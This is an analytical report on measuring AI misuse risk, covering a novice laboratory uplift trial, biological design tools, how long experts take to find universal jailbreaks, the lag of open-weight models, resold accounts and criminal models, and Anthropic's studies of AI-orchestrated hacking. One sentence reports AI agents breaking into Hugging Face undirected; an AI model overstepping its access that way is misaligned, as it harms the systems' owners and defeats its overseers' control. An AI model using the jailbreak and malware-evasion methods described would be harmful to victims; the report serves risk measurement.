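Before 2026, published trials of hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

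The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

Using harmless materials, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

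Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate by as much as three-quarters or multiplied it by as much as 2.6.

Results on the individual tasks give some evidence that AI helped. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the people who dropped out of one group may differ from those who dropped out of the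 other.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The range excludes the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect that matters for safety, but it doesn't exclude a doubling.

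### How large an effect the trial could detect

If AI had doubled the chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten people in the AI group would have finished on average, compared with about five in the other group. But both numbers vary by chance, and the statistical test counts a difference as significant only if one at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when AI has no effect.

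Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test. With this test, the number of successes that the AI group needs depends on how well the other group does, as these examples show:

| Successes among 76 people without AI | Chance of that number | Successes then needed among 77 people with AI | Chance of reaching it if AI doubles success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 10 | 57% |
| 5 | 18% | 13 | 21% |
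| 7 | 11% | 16 | 4% |

The trial's power is its overall chance of detecting the doubling. To calculate it, multiply the two percentages in each row and add up the results for every possible number of successes without AI:

power = Σ P(c) × P(AI group reaches k(c))

Here c is the number of successes without AI, and k(c) is the number that the AI group then needs. The total, between 28% and 29%, is the trial's chance of detecting a true doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated a power of 36% for a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required roughly 280 people in each group.

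The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters had also overestimated the success rates.

### Why high scores did not carry over

Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues tested novices with models from about the same time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet their results look very different:

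| Measure | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT score | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Score on the human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Participants who succeeded in growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | Not tested |
| Participants who completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Not tested |

Low statistical power explains only part of this contrast. AI raised the novices' VCT scores more than fivefold. If it had raised the completion rate for the core tasks as much, about a third of the AI group would have finished, and the trial would almost certainly have detected the effect. The benefit in the laboratory must therefore have been much smaller than on the written test.

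A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which people learn by practice and watching others. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

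But the trial also contains evidence against this explanation. The researchers expected novices to find growing cells difficult because it requires careful handling and a trained eye, but more than half of them managed it without AI. Assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right materials, proved much harder.

The models' advice was part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' conversations with the models, which found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong materials and the wrong method. A novice who follows wrong instructions will fail regardless of manual skill, and may not know enough to notice the mistake.

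Participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. However, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed in growing cells, so heavier use might not have changed much.

A trial could separate some of these explanations by adding a third group that receives correct instructions written by experts, but no AI. If this group failed as often as the others, hands-on skill would be the likely obstacle. If it did much better than the AI group, the obstacle would be the models' advice or the way people used it. Experts could then read the conversations to see whether the models gave bad answers to good questions, or whether participants ignored correct answers or never asked.

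### What is known about 2026 models

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. The closest evidence is about the quality of the models' advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models recommended the correct materials and method where mid-2025 models had gone wrong. According to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, the need for hands-on experience is overstated, and current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus.

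These findings make the 2025 result less reassuring. Better models should raise the success rate if bad advice was the main obstacle, but they may not if it was a lack of hands-on skill. Only a new trial can show which it was, because a novice can still fail with accurate advice.

OpenAI's precautionary High rating for GPT-6 Astra in biology depends on the same question, but nobody has yet published a laboratory trial with Astra.

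The main difficulty with laboratory trials is the time they take. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the 2025 trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of work by a team of four. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, proposes a separate programme of trials about every six months. Each would test several models together and check whether developers' quicker pre-release tests predict laboratory results well.

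Cost is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the money goes on setting up a trial, so adding another model costs relatively little. But running a trial every six months works only for models whose developers can tighten safeguards later, which excludes open-weight models.

Trials with novices may also give a late warning. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. If so, AI could already be helping trained people in the laboratory while novices still gain nothing. Trials with experts would test this, but METR expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success in original research is harder to define than success in an established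 procedure.

### Biological design tools

Like general-purpose chatbots, biological design tools could contribute to biological misuse. These tools are models trained on data such as protein or genetic sequences. They predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones, which makes them useful for developing medicines and vaccines. Their capabilities need a separate indicator because the VCT and chatbot trials do not measure them.

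One approach is to rate AI-enabled biological tools on how useful they would be for misuse and how easily people can obtain them. Chan and colleagues summarise an analysis that identified 1,107 such tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so anyone could obtain and modify them. Across the assessed tools, abilities relevant to misuse did not correlate with ease of access.

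The lack of correlation between how dangerous a tool is and how hard it is to obtain suggests that developers were not restricting tools in proportion to their danger. Repeating the ratings every year would show whether they had started to, and whether the number of tools that are both dangerous and open was rising. However, only 57 tools were assessed, and the potentially dangerous group could be as small as 13, so a few new releases could shift the percentage considerably.

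A high rating for a tool's abilities also does not show that someone could make a weapon with it. Predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller achievement than designing a working organism, and a new organism is not necessarily harmful. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. No published study has experimentally confirmed a new human pathogen designed by AI.

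Ratings of individual tools can become outdated even if the tools do not change. An open tool that requires specialist knowledge is of little use to most people, but a chatbot that can operate it may remove much of that barrier. In the ABC-Bench benchmark, every AI agent tested beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments. In three laboratory checks, a robot following a model's instructions assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Assessors would therefore need to check regularly whether widely available chatbots can operate each tool, and raise its access rating when they can.

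## Who can reach the capability: safeguards, open models and price

A chatbot that can run a dangerous biological tool or hack a network adds to the threat only if someone with bad intent can use it. With its safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, so the result does not show how many criminals could get the same help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accounts for access by multiplying expected harm by a factor for the release condition, but its evidence is weakest for that factor.

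Someone who wants a dangerous AI capability can try to defeat a closed model's safeguards, download an open-weight model, or buy access from a reseller. Most attackers will take the easiest route, so blocking one may achieve little if another remains available.

### Expert effort needed to defeat safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters that monitor conversations. AISI's testers measure how well these safeguards hold by posing as attackers and recording how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. A jailbreak counts only if the model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

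AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the other's. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so safeguards have only delayed its experts so far.

Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. AISI's testers often found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects, even from the same model. Some very recent systems could be broken with basic methods that were already widely available. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences. More capable models were not much harder to break. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

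The time also depends on who does the testing. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its specialists, while a criminal who has studied one system for months might be quicker.

Luck also affects how long an expert takes to find a weakness. If the chance of finding one were small and the same in every minute of searching, the times for two equally well-defended systems would still differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. AISI could reduce the role of luck by giving several teams of similar skill the same deadline and publishing the share that succeed.

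The two tests also measured different things. The 10-minute result relied on a weakness that was already public, whereas the testers had to discover a new one in the other system. The figure can therefore fall overnight when someone publishes a weakness. Discovering it may take 7 hours, but other people then need only the time it takes to look it up. If the discoverer shares it with 1,000 people, the original effort averages about 25 seconds each.

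The developer of a closed model can fix the weakness, which raises the figure again, so it would help to know both how long experts took to find each weakness and how long it stayed usable.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Strong safeguards on one model offer little protection once an equally able open-weight model exists. People can remove the open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot ban users. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when attackers can use it. The time open models take to match closed ones gives a rough estimate of that buffer.

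Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In October 2025 it found that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. The average for January to May 2026 was four months.

For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The time since that date is that day's lag, and Epoch averages the daily figures. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average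 lag grew from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. That was above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. By the stricter test, which counts from Gemini 3 Pro's release, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind on its first day. If no better open model had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have grown to more than six months, even though neither model had changed.

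The lag may be longer than Epoch's average. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their strongest models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a measured lag of four months nearly eight.

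### The lag in hacking

AISI directly measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking by giving both the same tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing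 in a long task.

These figures describe the best open model, and others can be further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when new.

More recently, Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open model in October, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch used a different measure from the July estimate, so the gap has not necessarily widened since then. Epoch's measure, its cyber index, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

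AISI tested only hacking, so it rules out drawing conclusions about other abilities from its result. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with four months on the general index. AISI has also seen early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning a dangerous skill while leaving useful ones intact. A developer could do this for biology and still train its model heavily on code, so measuring the lag in biology requires tests of biology.

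### When an unrestricted equal would arrive

Suppose a developer releases a model with new hacking abilities in April, but only to vetted security firms. Adding each estimated lag to that date gives the expected release month of an equally capable open model.

| Estimate of the lag in hacking | Length | Open model expected |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | 4 months | August |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | 6–7 months | October or November |
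| AISI, simulated networks, July 2026 | Almost 7 months | November |
| AISI, slowest figure for 2025 | 10 months | February |

Based on the 2026 estimates, hospitals and other likely targets would have four to seven months to prepare. They might have ten, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

The calculation assumes that the restricted model follows the usual trend. If it is three months ahead of that trend, each date becomes about three months later. AISI did not predict when open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

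Later tests allow a rough check of the table. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a new open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST reported that it performed significantly below the most recent closed models on hacking tasks, which fits the table. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive tasks. By October, Epoch's index placed GLM-5.3 roughly where closed models had been in March or April. That is too close to the April jump to show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up.

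An easier question is whether an open model has done the specific thing that caused concern. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model turned eight of them into working attacks on unpatched copies. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) later used GLM-5.3 to produce attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The two studies used different fixes, so they do not show that the models are equally capable. But an open model could do this kind of work less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

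The lag doesn't matter for some attackers. Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires the newest models. It describes an attacker who got useful results from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with only vague instructions, and estimates that Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, could now do as well. This estimate is untested, but it shows why the lag should be measured for a particular ability, since the time to prepare for common attacks may already be over.

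An open model may also need expensive hardware. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. If that general pattern holds for hacking, a home computer would be able to run a model with the same hacking ability as April's release within a year.

### Price per completed task

Developers charge for models by the token, but an attacker cares about the cost of a finished job. If someone can keep trying with the same chance of success each time, the average cost is:

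cost per completed task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate

A model with cheap tokens can therefore be expensive to use if it needs many of them or often fails. AISI's comparison of open and closed models includes both kinds of cost:

| Models compared | Cost of a 100-million-token attack run | Cost per short task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
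| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

DeepSeek was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token, but only about 45 times cheaper per solved task, probably because it used more tokens. GLM-5.2 had a larger price advantage per solved task (2.5 times cheaper) than per token (1.8 times cheaper).

The last column includes only tasks that both models always solved, so failure adds nothing to the cost. On harder tasks, failure can affect the cost more than anything else. DeepSeek fell short of Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, which Sonnet 4.5 had never completed, so $1.19 paid for only part of an attack.

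The cost of a task can also fall while the token price stays the same. When AISI improved the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, the model reached the same 25% success rate on a set of hacking tasks with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. At a constant token price, each success would have cost about an eighth as much.

A single average can obscure large differences in cost between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, but Engadget reported that its fastest run cost about $50. An attacker with a budget of $168 might therefore get one to three successes.

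A falling cost per attempt mainly increases the number of targets worth attacking. An attack is worthwhile when the payoff exceeds the cost divided by the chance of success. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* (the-geek.ru) reports that simulated attacks on company networks, run by the testing company Vals, cost $17 to $46 each with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with a DeepSeek model. At those costs, if one real attack in 1,000 succeeded, an attacker would need a payoff of at least $17,000 to $46,000 with GPT-6 Sol but only $2,000 to $3,000 with DeepSeek, which would make many small businesses worth attacking.

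That calculation counts only the cost of the model. If each attack also costs $500 in other expenses, such as servers and laundering the proceeds, cutting the AI bill from $30 to $3 lowers the total by only 5%, and the number of attacks would hardly change.

Price matters much more where AI replaces scarce experts. Turning a security fix into an attack used to be slow, specialised work. Ament and colleagues report that each working Firefox attack cost roughly $1,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* quotes Anthropic's claim that one person can process a month of fixes in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Many more criminals could afford these amounts than could hire a specialist.

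A fall in price is evidence that attacks will become more frequent, but it also helps defenders, who may find and fix more flaws for the same money. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, thinks lower prices give security teams a strong reason to use open models.

### Resold accounts and malicious models

People who cannot or will not open an account in their own name can buy access from someone else. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) describes intermediaries who create large numbers of fraudulent accounts with AI companies and sell anonymous use of them. The companies can still see some of this activity, but the fraudulent accounts hide who is behind it. Restricting access to vetted users could fail in the same way if a reseller obtained a vetted account.

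Other sellers offer models for criminal use. WormGPT, one of the first, appeared in mid-2023, and later products include WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, which is free. Some are mainstream models whose safeguards the seller has already defeated, and others are open-weight models with extra training for attacks. Much of their ability therefore comes from existing models, so counting new products would overstate the growth in capability. Buyers don't have to get past the safeguards themselves, so AISI's 7 hours may be irrelevant to them.

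The AI trade is also merging with an older one, in which brokers break into organisations' networks and sell the access. A customer who bought from both could start an attack from inside the network, as the attacker does in The Last Ones.

Estimates of the market's size are poor. The Paris Peace Forum cites industry tracking that found about a 200% rise in mentions of malicious AI tools on underground platforms between 2023 and 2024, with further growth in 2025. A 200% rise means that mentions tripled, but the figure has several weaknesses:

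- Without the starting number, nobody can tell whether mentions rose from 100 to 300 or from 100,000 to 300,000.
- A mention may be an advertisement, a question, a joke or a complaint about a fraudulent seller. None of these is a sale.
- WormGPT appeared only halfway through 2023. If most mentions began then and continued at a steady rate, the 2024 total would have doubled without any growth in interest.
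- The total depends on which forums the trackers can see. Sellers who move to private messages disappear from the count, even if they gain customers.

Resale prices would probably be more informative than mentions. If an AI company charges $200 a month for an account and resellers ask $60 for the same access, fraudulent accounts must be cheap to create and the company's identity checks must be doing little to stop them. A rise in the resale price to $2,000 would mean either that the checks were making access harder to get or that many more people wanted it. To tell these apart, investigators could also record how many sellers were active and how long their accounts lasted before the company closed them.

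Investigators would also have to make test purchases, because an advertised price means little if the seller takes the money and delivers nothing. A test purchase can reveal which model the buyer is using, and investigators could then run the standard hacking tasks on it. The results would show how much capability a criminal can buy, and at what price.

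## Misuse observed in accounts, incidents and exploited flaws

A test purchase shows what a criminal could buy, but records of actual misuse are needed to show how many criminals use AI and what harm they do with it. AI companies, security firms, journalists and vulnerability researchers all keep such records, and many of their figures have risen steeply. But counts of misuse also rise when people look harder for it, and none of these observers sees a whole attack.

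### What each observer sees

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to improve a password-stealing program, then sends it to a company's staff and later copies the customer database. The chatbot's developer sees the request but does not learn whether the theft succeeded. A firm that monitors the company's network may notice the data leaving, and a firm whose security software runs on the staff's computers may notice the program. Neither firm can tell from this evidence that a chatbot helped write the program.

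The Paris Peace Forum's July 2026 paper describes the same division between model, network and device security. Pooling the three sets of records would not fully solve the problem, because there is no agreed standard for marking a cyber incident as AI-related. People responding to an attack also can't be relied on to identify AI use, since their job is to stop the attack rather than work out who or what wrote the malware.

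In the same paper, the Forum cites the security firm CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% rise in AI-enabled operations in 2025, which is based on data on more than 250 groups of attackers. But the Forum also says that firms that monitor networks and devices usually cannot establish that an attacker used AI.

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), instead describes the 89% as a rise in activity by "AI-enabled adversaries". The two descriptions would give different counts. If a gang carries out 100 attacks and analysts detect AI use in only one, that is one AI-enabled operation but possibly 100 attacks by an AI-enabled adversary. The second count could rise simply because analysts had identified more gangs as AI users.

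Measures of attack speed avoid this problem because nobody has to establish whether the attacker used AI. According to CrowdStrike, intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine they broke into, down from 48 minutes in 2024. That is a fall of about 40%. Adrian and colleagues call it a 65% reduction, but 65% is the increase in the attackers' speed.

Faster attacks do not necessarily involve AI. Adrian and colleagues note that most of the detected attacks used no malware and moved through authorised routes. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can move quickly without AI.

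### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI misuse published by a model developer. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' methods, so the sample is not random and probably leaves out many accounts that Anthropic caught early.

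For each account, they summarized the activity, identified the techniques in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of an intrusion. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 stages.

Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware, and 84% used it to help avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network).

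Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts: the threat posed by the actor, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas usually multiply their parts, but Guru and colleagues added them because they often lack evidence about one part.

An account's owner might have clear criminal intent and have used Claude to build working malware, but have no known victim. If the account got 90%, 90% and 0% on these three parts of the score, and each part counted for a third, adding them would give 60 points and multiplying them would give none. An investigator would want to see that account near the top of the list. Multiplication is better for estimating expected harm, since malware that never reaches a victim does no damage. The additive score therefore measures how much attention an account deserves,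 and an account with 80 points is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one with 40.

The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. A suspected state-sponsored group, whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so the number of catalogued techniques could stay flat while the most worrying kind of use grew.

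Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This result may be partly circular, because lateral movement has one of the highest weights in the scoring.

The main finding is that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic takes this to suggest that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily.

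### Whether better detection explains the rise

Chance probably doesn't explain the rise of 22.6 percentage points. If the 832 accounts split about evenly between the two periods, random variation would account for roughly 7 points in either direction. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed, and a simple calculation shows how much detection would have had to improve to produce the whole rise.

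It is easiest to work with odds, the number of riskier accounts for each lower-risk one:

odds in the study = odds among all malicious accounts × (chance of including a riskier account / chance of including a lower-risk one)

The odds in the study rose from 0.50 (33.5 to 66.5) to 1.28 (56.1 to 43.9), a factor of about 2.5. If Anthropic became 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts relative to the others, the whole rise would appear even though the attackers had not changed. In this invented example, 1,000 riskier and 2,000 lower-risk accounts are active in each period:

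| Period | Riskier accounts caught | Lower-risk accounts caught | Riskier share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 100 (10%) | 200 (10%) | 33% |
| Second six months | 254 (25.4%) | 200 (10%) | 56% |

A 2.5-fold improvement could be the combined effect of several smaller changes. To enter the study, an account had to attract attention, lead to an investigation and leave a detailed enough record. If each of these steps came to favour riskier accounts by a further 36%, the three together would multiply the odds by 2.5.

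The scoring could also have changed. It relies on Anthropic's own classifiers, the programs that flag harmful requests, so an updated classifier might give the same behaviour a higher score. A small rise in scores can also produce a large rise in the share above the cut-off for medium risk. If the scores formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would raise the share above a fixed cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%. Publishing the average score for each period would show how much the scores changed.

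Guru and colleagues support their interpretation with a shift in methods. In the second period, they saw 8.9% more searching for user accounts inside networks and 6.2% more automated data theft, but 12% less tool-building and 8.6% less phishing. This shift is consistent with a real move towards live attacks, but also with better detection, because a detector that catches more of the people who attack networks directly will find more account searching and data theft.

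Some of the rise is probably real, since models became much better at hacking during that year and Anthropic found operations of a kind it had not seen before, but the study cannot show how much. The share of riskier accounts also cannot support the study's claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Testing that claim would require the number of malicious accounts and the total number of users in each period, because a service with more customers would probably attract more criminals.

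Anthropic could get a better answer by running its newest detectors on records from both periods, if it has kept them. Checking a random sample of all accounts by hand would give a cleaner answer but would be expensive. If one account in 10,000 were malicious, reviewers would have to examine 100,000 to find about ten.

The problem may get worse in later editions. Anthropic has used the results to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk attackers, which should raise their share of the accounts it bans next year.

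### From advice to orchestration

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated attacks instead of just answering questions. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic had documented this method in the espionage campaign of November 2025 and has since found it among every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone individuals.

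One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If the malware was detected, the agents rebuilt it and tested it again until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another case, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

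Members of that collective also stole their victims' keys to AI services and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI developer would have seen suspicious activity from a legitimate customer's account, so a count of malicious accounts would have included the victim rather than the attacker.

Anthropic warns that its cases are not typical of misuse, because it selected the most notable and novel ones. The statement that AI ran or coordinated most of the operations therefore applies only to the selected cases. If a company stopped 1,000 operations and described the 20 most novel, AI might have run or coordinated all 20 of those but only 30 (3%) of the 1,000.

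Broader evidence suggests orchestration was less common than the September cases imply. Few of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement. The Paris Peace Forum found in July that most observed operations still used AI as an assistant or gave it only limited autonomy.

The cases are better evidence of what different attackers can now do. Anthropic was looking for new developments, so its cases help record when each kind of attacker first did something. According to Anthropic, a politically motivated hacker using stolen keys kept up a campaign against several victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is a judgement about what would have happened without AI, and there was no comparison group to test it. But a list of the dates when a state service, a gang and a lone amateur first ran the same kind of attack would show how quickly the skill was spreading,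 without an estimate of how common such attacks were.

All the cyber cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families of models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models and points to their additional safeguards. The safeguards may well explain this, but fewer people had access to some of those models, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

### Counting incidents from the news

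Public incident databases cover a wider range of incidents than any one company can observe. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches news articles for harm involving AI and groups reports of the same event. The nonprofit AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, which editors review.

These counts depend heavily on the press. If 1,000 incidents happen in each of two years, and newspapers report 5% of them in the first year and 10% in the second, the count doubles from 50 to 100. Interest in AI has grown so much that the share of incidents reported has almost certainly risen. Journalists also hear more about some kinds of misuse than others. A fake video of a politician is meant to be seen, whereas a company that has lost its trade secrets to spies may keep quiet.

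Each event usually counts once, so a fraud with 10,000 victims and an insulting reply from a chatbot each add one to the total. Many of the events are not misuse. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to.

Even where a criminal did use AI, it may have made little difference. In its contribution to the Paris Peace Forum's paper, INTERPOL says AI speeds up existing criminal markets and is often just one factor in a larger scheme. A romance scam that used one AI-generated photograph gets the same "AI-related" label as a scam run almost entirely by AI agents.

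Databases could record how AI was used as well as whether it was used. The Forum separates use into assistance, where a person directs every step; agentic use, where a person sets the goal and checks in; and full autonomy. A rise in agentic cases from 5% to 30% of fraud reports from the same set of newspapers would be much better evidence of a change than a rise in the total number of reports. Coverage could still distort this share, because journalists find autonomous attacks more newsworthy.

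### From disclosure to exploitation

The time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack is one of the most widely quoted signs that AI has made hacking more dangerous. Defenders have to install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported in November that the agency also sees AI shortening this time.

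The best-known series is the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Its method, set out in ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, starts with the public catalogue in which every known flaw gets a CVE number containing a year. It keeps only flaws with confirmed attacks, about 1.5% of the total, and calculates for each one:

gap = date of first known exploitation − date of disclosure

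A gap of zero or less means that attackers used the flaw by the day of its disclosure. The Clock then groups the flaws by the year in their number. Before calculating each year's mean, it drops the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the gaps. These are some of its results as of May 2026:

| Year in the flaw's number | Flaws counted | Median gap (days) | Mean gap (days) | Exploited by the day of disclosure |
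|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% |

### The "70 times shorter" claim

In October 2026, Saillofest (2026) published a chart in the French journal Le Grand Continent with the claim that this gap was nearly 70 times shorter in 2026 than in 2018. His article, *L'IA fait changer d'échelle les menaces cyber*, draws on the IMF's latest report on financial stability.

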